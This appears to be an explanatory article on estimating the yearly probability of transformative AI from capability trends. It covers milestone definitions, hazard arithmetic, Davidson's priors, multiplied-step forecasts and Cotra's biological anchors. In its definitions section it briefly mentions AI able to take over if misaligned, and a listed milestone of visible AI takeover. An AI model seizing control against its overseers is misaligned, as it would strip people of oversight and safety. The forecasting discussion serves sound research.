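# Estimating the yearly probability of transformative AI from trends in AI capabilities

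## What is a yearly probability of transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, so forecasters give probabilities rather than dates. The yearly probability is the chance that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. Statisticians call this the hazard. Actuaries use the same quantity to price life insurance, such as the chance that an 80-year-old dies before turning 81.

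A yearly probability of transformative AI is meaningful only if the forecaster defines what counts as arrival and specifies which of several similar-looking probabilities the number is.

### What counts as arrival

The comparison with the industrial revolution indicates how large the change must be, but gives no test for whether it has happened. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests some markers. AI would be transformative once it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or had doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could easily happen years apart. Ord accepts the vagueness, and compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual loose term for AI about as capable as a person, to a cloud on a mountainside.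 Hikers who reach the first haze may disagree about whether they are in the cloud yet, but later they all agree that they are above it.

A vague definition is a problem for a yearly probability, because the number depends on the event not having happened earlier. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the policy writer Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition. Cotra disagreed. People who disagree in this way cannot usefully compare their probabilities for 2027, because one of them thinks the event has already happened.

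Forecasters have mostly responded by swapping transformative AI for narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose best-known member is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, works with a ladder of them:

- **Automated Coder**: an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher**: roughly, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
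- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first and last of these appear in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the middle one appears in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). All three describe what an AI can do. Other people use "timelines" to refer to events in the world. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists the first physical impact, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. Another kind of late milestone is self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running without people. In *Asterisk* magazine's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra said it was more likely than not to arrive within ten years.

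*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) shows most clearly how much the choice matters. It starts from a thought experiment about how far output would fall if every human were removed from a sector of the economy. Farming output would fall by 100% today, as it would have in the year 1000, because ploughs and combine harvesters can't run a farm by themselves. Cotra says a sector reaches *adequacy* when the fall would first be less than 100%, meaning that machines could keep the sector running alone, however badly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing all the humans would. In AI research, this means that an AI company would lose more by reverting to 2020-era AI than by firing its human researchers. A sector reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the humans left. Chess has already reached it if output is measured in wins per dollar, which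 a human partner would lower.

The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines don't have to add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Removing machinery from farming would probably cut yields by well over 90%, and removing the farmers would cut them by 100%. So AI can contribute a lot without having reached adequacy. Cotra applies the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production (the chips, the factories that make them, the power plants and so on), for six milestones in total.

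In April 2026 Cotra expected AI research adequacy within a couple of years, and would not have been totally shocked to learn that it had already passed. In the full text on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra allows another couple of years to reach parity and at most one more to reach supremacy. Read literally, that is about two, four and five years from the date of writing. Forecasters who agree about AI progress could therefore give forecasts that differ by a factor of two if one means adequacy and the other parity, or two and a half if the other means supremacy. This is why Cotra says the definition can "double or triple" a median forecast that is only a few years out. The same three-year gap would make little difference to a forecast of forty years.

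Cotra earlier defined fully automated AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. That threshold is arbitrary, and changing it to 5% or 60% would change the date. Cotra also points out that adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research over to AIs as soon as they might barely be able to do it.

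Long-range forecasts can be sensitive to wording too. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median AGI date of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Cotra's dates may already be too late. In November 2026, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* discussed a METR investigation which found that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR's investigators thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra's naive extrapolation from this reached superintelligence within a year, which would shrink the gaps between the research milestones to months.

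### Three numbers that look alike

Once the milestone is settled, let F(t) be the forecaster's current probability that it will have been reached by the end of year t. This *cumulative probability* is the figure forecasters most often publish. For example, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raised his cumulative probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

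The *probability assigned to a year today* is the amount that year adds to the cumulative probability, F(t) − F(t−1). These amounts, summed over all years and added to the probability that transformative AI never arrives, equal 100%.

The *yearly probability* is that slice divided by the chance that the event is still to come when the year begins:

h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)]

Human deaths show the difference. A newborn has a tiny chance of dying at age 100, because few people live that long. Someone who reaches 100 has roughly a one in three chance of dying within the year. The first number is the part of the newborn's probability distribution that falls at age 100, and the second is a hazard, the chance of dying within a year given survival to the start of it.

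To go back from yearly probabilities to a cumulative one, multiply the chances of *non*-arrival. For the event not to have happened by the end of year t, it must fail to happen in year 1, then in year 2, and so on:

F(t) = 1 − [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

Suppose the yearly probability is a constant 10%. The cumulative probability is then 10% after one year, 19% after two (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and 27.1% after three. Viewed from today, the probabilities that transformative AI first arrives in the first, second and third years are 10%, 9% and 8.1%. These fall even though the yearly probability stays the same, because transformative AI may already have arrived in an earlier year. Adding up the yearly probabilities would give 30% after three years, which is slightly too high, and 100% after ten years, when the correct figure is about 65%.

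### Kokotajlo's distribution, term by term

A real forecast shows how far the three numbers can diverge. Ord's Forethought essay reports Kokotajlo's distribution for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as it stood in March 2026, and cuts it up by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. (Ord calls the event "transformative AI" at this point. Kokotajlo's forecast concerns what an AI can do, and the world might take longer to change.)

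The third term's 13% is small partly because Kokotajlo expected the event to have happened by then, so it doesn't mean that the danger will have mostly passed by the mid-2030s. If the event has not happened by January 2029, 72% of the original probability remains, and the chance that it happens in the next term is 35/72, or about 49%. If it has not happened by January 2033 either, 37% remains, and the chance that it happens in the third term is 13/37, or about 35%.

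The average yearly probability is the constant h that, applied every year, gives the chance over the whole period. For the next term, 1 − (1 − h)⁴ = 0.49, so h is about 15%. The current term had a little under three years left in March 2026. The last three columns here are illustrative calculations from Ord's percentages.

| Presidential term | Assigned in March 2026 | If it has not happened before the term | Average yearly probability | Cumulative by end of term |
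|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 11% | 28% |
| Next, 2029–2033 | 35% | about 49% | about 15% | 63% |
| The one after, 2033–2037 | 13% | about 35% | about 10% | 76% |

So the third term's slice is less than half the size of the first's, but its yearly probability is almost the same. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was after 2050, so less than 14 points of probability fell between January 2037 and the end of 2050. If transformative AI has not arrived by January 2037, the yearly probability over that period averages no more than about 6%. The yearly probability therefore rises and then falls, and it falls mostly because a long wait is evidence that the problem is harder than it looked.

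Within weeks of this distribution's publication, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for the same milestone about a year and a half earlier. By 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Because only weeks of 2026 remained, this is nearly a yearly probability for 2027, and it is three to six times the 11% a year in the table. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but feared that some people were overreacting. He put the probability of even the easier milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, below 50%.

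The November range also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group adopted this kind of condition in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained that their forecasts now assume AI goes as fast as is technically feasible. To get the probability in the actual world, a reader has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster gives 50% for 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule 2027 out, the unconditional probability is 40%.

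### Why one year is a poor summary

In March, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030. A reader could not work out the yearly probabilities from either date. The most likely year is only the one with the highest probability, and Kokotajlo gave just a 27% chance that the event would have happened by the end of 2028. If the yearly probability stays at 10%, as in the earlier illustration, the most likely year is always the next one, however long the event takes to arrive.

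A median does a little better, but very different forecasts can share one. If a forecaster gives transformative AI a constant 10% chance each year, the cumulative probability passes one half in the seventh year. A second forecaster who thinks it is impossible for five years, and then gives it a 30% chance each year, reaches the same median. Yet the first forecaster puts the probability for next year at 10%, and the second puts it at zero.

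Named years are also easy to misread. Ord writes that "most people interpret" a year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event has not happened. The title year of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was the authors' most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In November 2025 they had to add a note explaining this.

Ord instead proposes holding and reporting a broad distribution. One reason is that well-informed people from different fields give very different dates. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that the others are almost certainly wrong, even though one's equals turn out to be closer to the truth about half the time. The other reason is that the experts are themselves unsure. Kokotajlo, a leading voice for short timelines, had an 80% interval running from 2027 to beyond 2050. In a set of prominent forecasts that the research group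 Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide.

Some of the spread between experts' forecasts must come from their forecasting different milestones, so the spread overstates how much they disagree about any single event. Ord warns about this when comparing forecasts. The uncertainty within each person's forecast is harder to explain this way, and it is enough to support the argument.

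Ord's distribution, for AI that could take over and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. It gives about a one in five chance that such AI arrives in the next five years, or about 4% a year. Ord applies this to writing a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. A one in five chance that the book comes too late still leaves it with 80% of its expected value. A broad distribution does not have to give next year a low probability. If one forecaster gives 50% for 2027 and another gives 2%, someone who weights them equally ends up at 26%.

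Forecasters produce these distributions in two main ways. In *extrapolation*, they project a measured quantity, such as how much faster software engineers work with AI, to the threshold where they assume the milestone occurs. In *elicitation*, they ask people for estimates through surveys, forecasting panels or prediction markets, and combine the answers. Forecasters often use both, because extrapolation still requires someone to judge where the threshold lies.

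## What would the estimate be without any capability data?

Before projecting any trend, a forecaster can estimate the yearly probability of transformative AI without considering how good AI has become. This estimate is a *prior*, a probability held before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet. AGI here means software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

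### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest method for this kind of problem comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed at the start that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This equals the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

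For AGI, each year is a trial, and every year so far has failed to produce it. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years by 2020, which gives 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Almost everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

The same formula implies that the people at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten years. That is too optimistic, because ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and an estimate that starts that high is still too high after 64 years without AGI. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which it shouldn't. The chance for the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

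### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's structure but let the forecaster choose four inputs: the probability that the first trial succeeds, a number of "virtual successes", a start date, and what counts as a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2, v = 1. (In statistical terms, the starting belief about p is a beta distribution with parameters v and v(N − 1).)

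The number of virtual successes, v, determines how fast failures lower the estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. The estimate falls to 1/1100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson found the first drop much too large and the last much too small, and settled on values of v between 0.5 and 1. Setting v to 1 also makes the first-trial probability easy to interpret, because a probability of 1/N then means an even chance of success within N − 1 trials. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 in 1956 means an even chance of AGI within 299 years.

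That first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Davidson looked at eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had set and reached, and found that the median time to success was 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from this list, Davidson thought a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort was a conservative reading, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Perhaps two technological changes in history were on the scale of AGI, which suggests a ceiling of about 1/130. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak, preferred a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and used 1/300 as the central figure.

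With a 1956 start, one virtual success and calendar years as trials, the yearly probability of AGI after 64 failed years is 1/(300 + 64), or about 0.27%. The chance of 16 more failed years is 363/379, so the chance of AGI within those 16 years is about 4%. The table compares other starting points. Its yearly figures and the first two percentages in Laplace's row are illustrative calculations from the formula.

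| First-trial probability | AGI within 50 years of 1956 | AGI within 100 years of 1956 | Yearly probability after 64 failures | AGI by 2036, if not by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 99% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 50% | 0.61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 25% | 0.27% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 0.09% | 1.5% |

In the bottom row, 64 years of failure have lowered the yearly probability only from 0.10% to 0.09%. Decades of failed attempts are therefore a poor argument for a very low estimate. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have thought from the start that it would take many centuries.

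The start date makes less difference than one might expect. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts the 8.9% in the table to 0.22% if every year counts equally. But a year of ancient history contained far less technological progress than a modern one. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate rose to 4–5%.

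### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial is crude, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson's second version counts a trial each time the total stock of researcher-years grows by 1%. The reason for using percentage growth comes from a standard economic model of research, dA/dt = δLA^φ, where A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. If φ is below 1, A grows as a power of total researcher-years, so every 1% added to the stock of research raises A by the same percentage. Davidson assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

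If AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, this version would match the calendar-year one. Davidson put the actual growth at about 11%. To illustrate the effect, suppose each year therefore counts as roughly 2.5 ordinary years. The past 64 years then count as about 160 failed trials and the next 16 as about 40 new trials, so the chance by 2036 is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. The yearly probability rises less than 2.5-fold, from 0.27% to about 0.54%, because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed.

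The third version counts 1% increases in the computation used for the largest training run so far. Davidson expected computing to keep getting cheaper and spending on the largest run to rise from $4.6 million in 2020 to between $100 million and $100 billion by 2036. On those assumptions, the central estimate is 15%. Part of the increase comes from giving half the weight to the theory that AGI was impossible until computers could match the brain, which means starting the count much later and discarding most of the failures.

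Davidson gave the three versions equal weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then shifted weight away from versions that made 64 years of failure unlikely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (an average of about 0.5% a year over 16 years) and a 20% chance by 2100. The 2036 figure ranged from 1% with pessimistic inputs to 18% with optimistic ones. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, gives about 11% before 2050 for the same distribution.

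### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

The calendar-year version treats each year as an attempt that might produce AGI, though nobody in 1956 made an attempt that might have succeeded that year. The yearly probability is also highest in the first year and falls every year after, even though research accumulates. Davidson agreed that this is unrealistic but argued that it hardly affects the answer. The trials are a way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort required, and a reader can judge that distribution directly.

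Davidson also tested models in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs. The yearly probability in these models starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines, which is much more believable. When Davidson held the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, requiring two breakthroughs raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The estimates stay close because the person in isolation doesn't know how many breakthroughs remain, and there might be just one.

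The choice of comparisons is harder to defend. Reviewers proposed others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Davidson replied that alchemy calls for different inputs, with a much earlier start date and a higher chance that the goal is impossible. That is reasonable, but it means the estimate depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement. Davidson thought reasonable people could differ from the chosen first-trial probabilities by a factor of three or more in either direction. Such judgements are also too imprecise to reflect a small change in the definition of AGI, which can move a near-term forecast by years.

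The most serious weakness of this estimate is that it deliberately ignores what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The suggested correction was to assume no AGI by 2025, which cut the chance by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%, or about 0.4% a year. By late 2026, ignoring capabilities makes the figures too low instead. The AI Futures Project, which does consider capabilities, gives 35–65% to Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down. That is around a hundred times the yearly figure for the person in isolation. The calendar-year version counts the six years from 2020 to 2026 as six more failures, which lowers the yearly probability from 1/364 to 1/370 regardless of what AI learned to do in those years.

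Davidson presented the result as a starting point for people to adjust, and said that the framework is less useful when one can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. For example, extrapolation is a better way to forecast the number of transistors on a chip. The prior therefore deserves less weight today the better we can measure how far AI is from the goal.

### Multiplying the steps

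Another method that doesn't need a capability trend is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. The product gets smaller with each added requirement. In one of Davidson's examples, a single breakthrough has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so three independent breakthroughs with the same odds have a 0.8% chance of all arriving by then.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies this method with ten steps, each given a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. To count as transformative, AI must by 2043 be able to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and be in use on a large scale. Even a superhuman AI would not count if it cost too much to run.

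| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AIs learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AIs do not themselves cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
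| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The paper acknowledges that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The usual objection is that the steps are correlated, since a world that achieves one is more likely to achieve the next. Suppose a project needs three steps, each with a 90% chance in a world of fast progress and 10% in a world of slow progress, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each step alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The true chance of all three is 36.5%, because success at the first step is strong evidence that progress is fast. The correct numbers to multiply are the chances of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, which are 50%, 82% and 89%.

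So correlation doesn't invalidate the method, as long as each probability is estimated assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they estimated theirs this way. They expected a world on course for AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster, but also to face more danger from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, so correlation raises some of their probabilities and lowers others.

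Some of their numbers still look too low by this standard. The 16% for running costs rests on an estimate of how much computation an AGI would need, spread evenly over ten bands from less than a hundred-thousandth of a human brain to more than a hundred thousand brains. This puts a 50% chance on an AGI needing more computation than one brain, which by their figures would have cost at least $250,000 an hour to run in 2023. But this step assumes that researchers have already found algorithms that work and that learn quickly, and they could hardly know this if they couldn't afford to run the algorithms. Removing the top five bands would double the 16%. The order of the steps is also a problem. If chip production has already grown enormously, a war that stops it has mostly been avoided, so the 30% chance of derailment by war partly counts the same risk twice. The paper acknowledges in a note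 that a different order might sometimes make more sense.

The first three steps have already happened for a large part of software work. Because progress had so often disappointed, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that the algorithms would come. Of the 31 predictions they listed for self-driving cars, 27 had proved too optimistic. They also argued that people learn a job through decades of practice, and that an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human can. Yet Redwood Research found in 2026 that AIs can often complete massive software tasks when the results are easy to check. Companies routinely buy such work, which they could not afford at $250,000 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had foreseen how this might happen. They were nearly certain that if AGI arrived at human prices by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computation than a brain.

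AI still can't make a soufflé or do most other physical work. The robots and the enormous expansion of chips and power also remain to be achieved, and the five possible derailments could still happen. For illustration, setting the first three steps to 100% and leaving the other seven alone raises the product from 0.4% to about 10%. That is too generous for a definition that covers nearly all valuable work, but it shows that most of the original pessimism came from those three steps. Also dropping the robots, an option the paper offered sceptical readers, raises the product to about 17%, or a little over 1% a year from 2027 to 2042. A forecaster whose milestone is AI that can do AI research, rather than an economy that runs on AI labour, could also drop much of the requirement for chips and power.

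## Why can a small yearly probability grow quickly?

A forecaster who tracks progress towards a goal can raise their estimate from 3% to almost 50% in four years, and can predict that rise from the start. Estimates that ignore capabilities, such as Davidson's calendar-year prior, change very little from one year to the next.

### An uncertain threshold

Suppose transformative AI arrives when a single measure of capability, c, reaches a threshold. This measure could be effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, so the forecaster describes it with a probability density f and a cumulative distribution F over capability levels. F(c) is the probability that the threshold is at or below c. Each year, c rises by g units.

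In a short time Δt, capability moves from c to c + gΔt. The event happens in that time if the threshold lies in the strip between them, which has a probability of about f(c) × gΔt. The forecaster also knows that the threshold isn't anywhere below c, because the event would then have happened already. The probability of that was 1 − F(c). Dividing by it, and expressing the result per year, gives

h ≈ g × f(c) / [1 − F(c)]

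The yearly probability therefore depends on the speed of progress and on how much of the remaining probability lies just ahead. It's like looking for a turning on an unfamiliar road. Driving faster makes you more likely to reach it in the next minute, and so does entering the stretch where you expect to find it.

The approximation works while h is small. When f changes a lot over a whole year, the exact version is [F(c + g) − F(c)] / [1 − F(c)].

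This example measures capability in doublings and assumes that the number of doublings left to reach the threshold is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, excluding values below zero. The table gives the yearly probability of transformative AI at two speeds of progress. The last column also assumes a 40% chance that this trend never leads to transformative AI, however far it goes.

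| Year | 3 doublings a year | 1.5 doublings a year | 3 doublings a year, 40% chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| 3 | 29% | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 48% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| 6 | 78% | 18% | 11% |
| **Cumulative after six years** | **98%** | **40%** | **59%** |

Progress in the second column never speeds up. The yearly probability rises at first because capability is entering the range where the threshold probably lies. As estimated today, the chance of crossing the threshold in a particular year peaks at 29% in year 4 and falls to 20% in year 5. The yearly probability keeps rising in year 5 because it is that 20% divided by the 31% chance that the threshold has not been crossed earlier.

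Halving the speed of the trend cuts the yearly probability by much more than half. In year 4, the probability is 8% instead of 48%, because the slower trend advances less each year and is still at capability levels where the threshold is less likely to be.

The figures also depend on the spread. If the standard deviation is 2 doublings instead of 4, the first four figures at the faster speed become 0.02%, 2%, 29% and 77%. If two people expect the threshold at the same distance, only the one who is fairly sure where it lies can nearly rule out next year.

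### Why the number can fall again

In the last column, the yearly probability peaks at 23% and then drops, although capability keeps growing at the same rate. It drops because each year without transformative AI is evidence that the trend doesn't lead to it. The probability that the trend doesn't lead to transformative AI starts at 40%, passes 50% after three years and reaches 97% after six. Kokotajlo's distribution rose and fell in the same way, over a longer period.

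A slowdown would also lower the yearly probability. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he was at first sceptical of giving this decade so much of the probability, because it seemed like special pleading. He then decided that forecasters should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute AGI needs, rather than directly about the year. The essay estimated that AI would cross more than ten orders of magnitude this decade and then slow sharply as spending and hardware run into limits. Moore's law, the long trend of improving chips, delivered only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its best.

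Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude, and AI crosses one a year for ten years without reaching the threshold. The yearly probability rises from 5% to 9%. If the pace then falls to 0.15 a year, the yearly probability drops to 1.5%. That drop comes entirely from the fall in g and requires no new information about where the threshold is.

### Does the chance grow exponentially?

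If the yearly probability starts at 1% and doubles each year (1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%), the cumulative probability after five years is 28%. With a constant yearly probability of 1%, it is 5%. The doubling can't continue past year 7, when the yearly probability reaches 64%, because the next doubling would take it to 128%.

In the forum thread *What's a good probability distribution family*, a commenter argued that the usual bell curve around some year like 2040 is wrong because the chance of AGI grows exponentially. If computing power grows exponentially and the risk at any time is proportional to it, AGI becomes almost certain soon after its chance becomes noticeable. The commenter's example was 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040.

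Those three figures fit together surprisingly well. If the yearly rate of risk keeps doubling, it takes about 2.7 doublings for the cumulative probability to go from 10% to 50%, and another 2.7 to go from 50% to 99%. Five years for each step means a doubling about every 22 months, which is close to Moore's law. (This is a calculation from the commenter's dates, not one made in the thread.)

Someone replied that a cumulative probability can't grow exponentially forever, because it can't exceed 1. The commenter accepted that the model needed some adjustment, such as using odds. The reply's other objection weakens the forecast more. Even if the exponential model is right, its growth rate is uncertain, so the forecaster should average over many growth rates. As an illustration, if the chance by 2030 is still 10% but the risk is equally likely to double every 22 months or every 66 months, the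 chance by 2040 falls from 99% to about 65%.

Risk may not be proportional to computing power. Assuming that it is gives every extra unit of computation the same chance of producing AGI, so each doubling adds about as much risk as all the earlier ones together. Davidson's prior instead gives every 1% increase in computation the same chance. With steady growth, the yearly probability is then flat, or falls slowly as failures accumulate. The threshold model lies between these, since f can put the probability wherever the forecaster has reason to. To justify a steep rise, the forecaster therefore needs an argument about where the threshold lies, in addition to exponential growth in computing.

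### Getting closer, or learning that it was closer

A forecaster's yearly probability can rise because AI has moved closer to the threshold, as expected. It can also rise because the forecaster learns that the threshold is closer, or progress faster, than they had believed. A coherent forecaster can predict only the first kind of rise, though people often confuse the two.

Suppose a forecaster estimates a 15% chance of transformative AI by some date, and a test result is due next month. If good and bad results are equally likely, and a good one would raise the estimate to 25%, a bad one has to lower it to 5%. Otherwise the average of the two possible estimates would differ from 15%, and the forecaster should change the current estimate to that average.

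A forecaster can tell the causes apart by keeping the date fixed. In the 3-doublings example, the chance of arrival by the end of year 4 is 69% at the start. If transformative AI doesn't arrive, that chance falls to 68% after one year, 63% after two and 48% after three. Over the same period, the yearly probability rises from 3% to 48%. Both changes follow from the same distribution, and the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet.

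After nine doublings without transformative AI, the expected distance to the threshold has fallen from about 10 doublings to about 3.6. It has fallen by only about 6.4 doublings, rather than nine, because the absence of transformative AI so far rules out the lowest thresholds and so raises the estimate of where the threshold lies.

So when a forecaster raises the probability that an event will happen by a *fixed* date, the reason is new information, not the passage of time. New information led Greenblatt to nearly double his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. A long run of changes in the same direction suggests that the forecaster has been too slow to respond to evidence, though one wrong assumption about speed can also cause such a run.

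### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, usually known as Bio Anchors, is the best-known early forecast to use an uncertain threshold. Cotra estimated when an AI developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative model. She announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

Cotra estimated the threshold by asking how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra looked for ways to count the computation that went into producing it. Epoch AI's guide to the report lists the resulting anchors with their medians and weights.

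| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model as powerful as a brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
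| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | More than any of these | – | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a small change to it has helped. Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty because it could be anywhere from a second to decades. The evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor had a nematode worm's brain and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

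The anchors combine into a density f that spans more than a dozen orders of magnitude, with a median of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-3, the largest AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. The bottom row resembles the 40% chance of "never" in the earlier example. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson notes that a forecaster using the framework can put some probability on no amount of computation being enough.

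Cotra combined three trends to estimate the speed g. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, levelling off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation required. These rates give an illustrative total of about 1.3 doublings of effective compute per year after 2025.

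The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also gives a 15% chance by 2036. As an illustration, these figures convert to a yearly probability of a little over 1% in the early 2030s, about 3% from 2036 to 2050, and just under 2% for the rest of the century. The yearly probability rises as computing power enters the range of the middle anchors, then falls as growth in computing power slows and continued failure to develop transformative AI becomes evidence for the most demanding anchors.

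### Where the threshold lies

Forecasters could accept Cotra's method and still disagree about f. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, and to estimate the chance that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. Kokotajlo's answer was 90%. Cotra's distribution implied roughly 50% at 10³⁵ FLOP, which is a trillion times GPT-3's computation.

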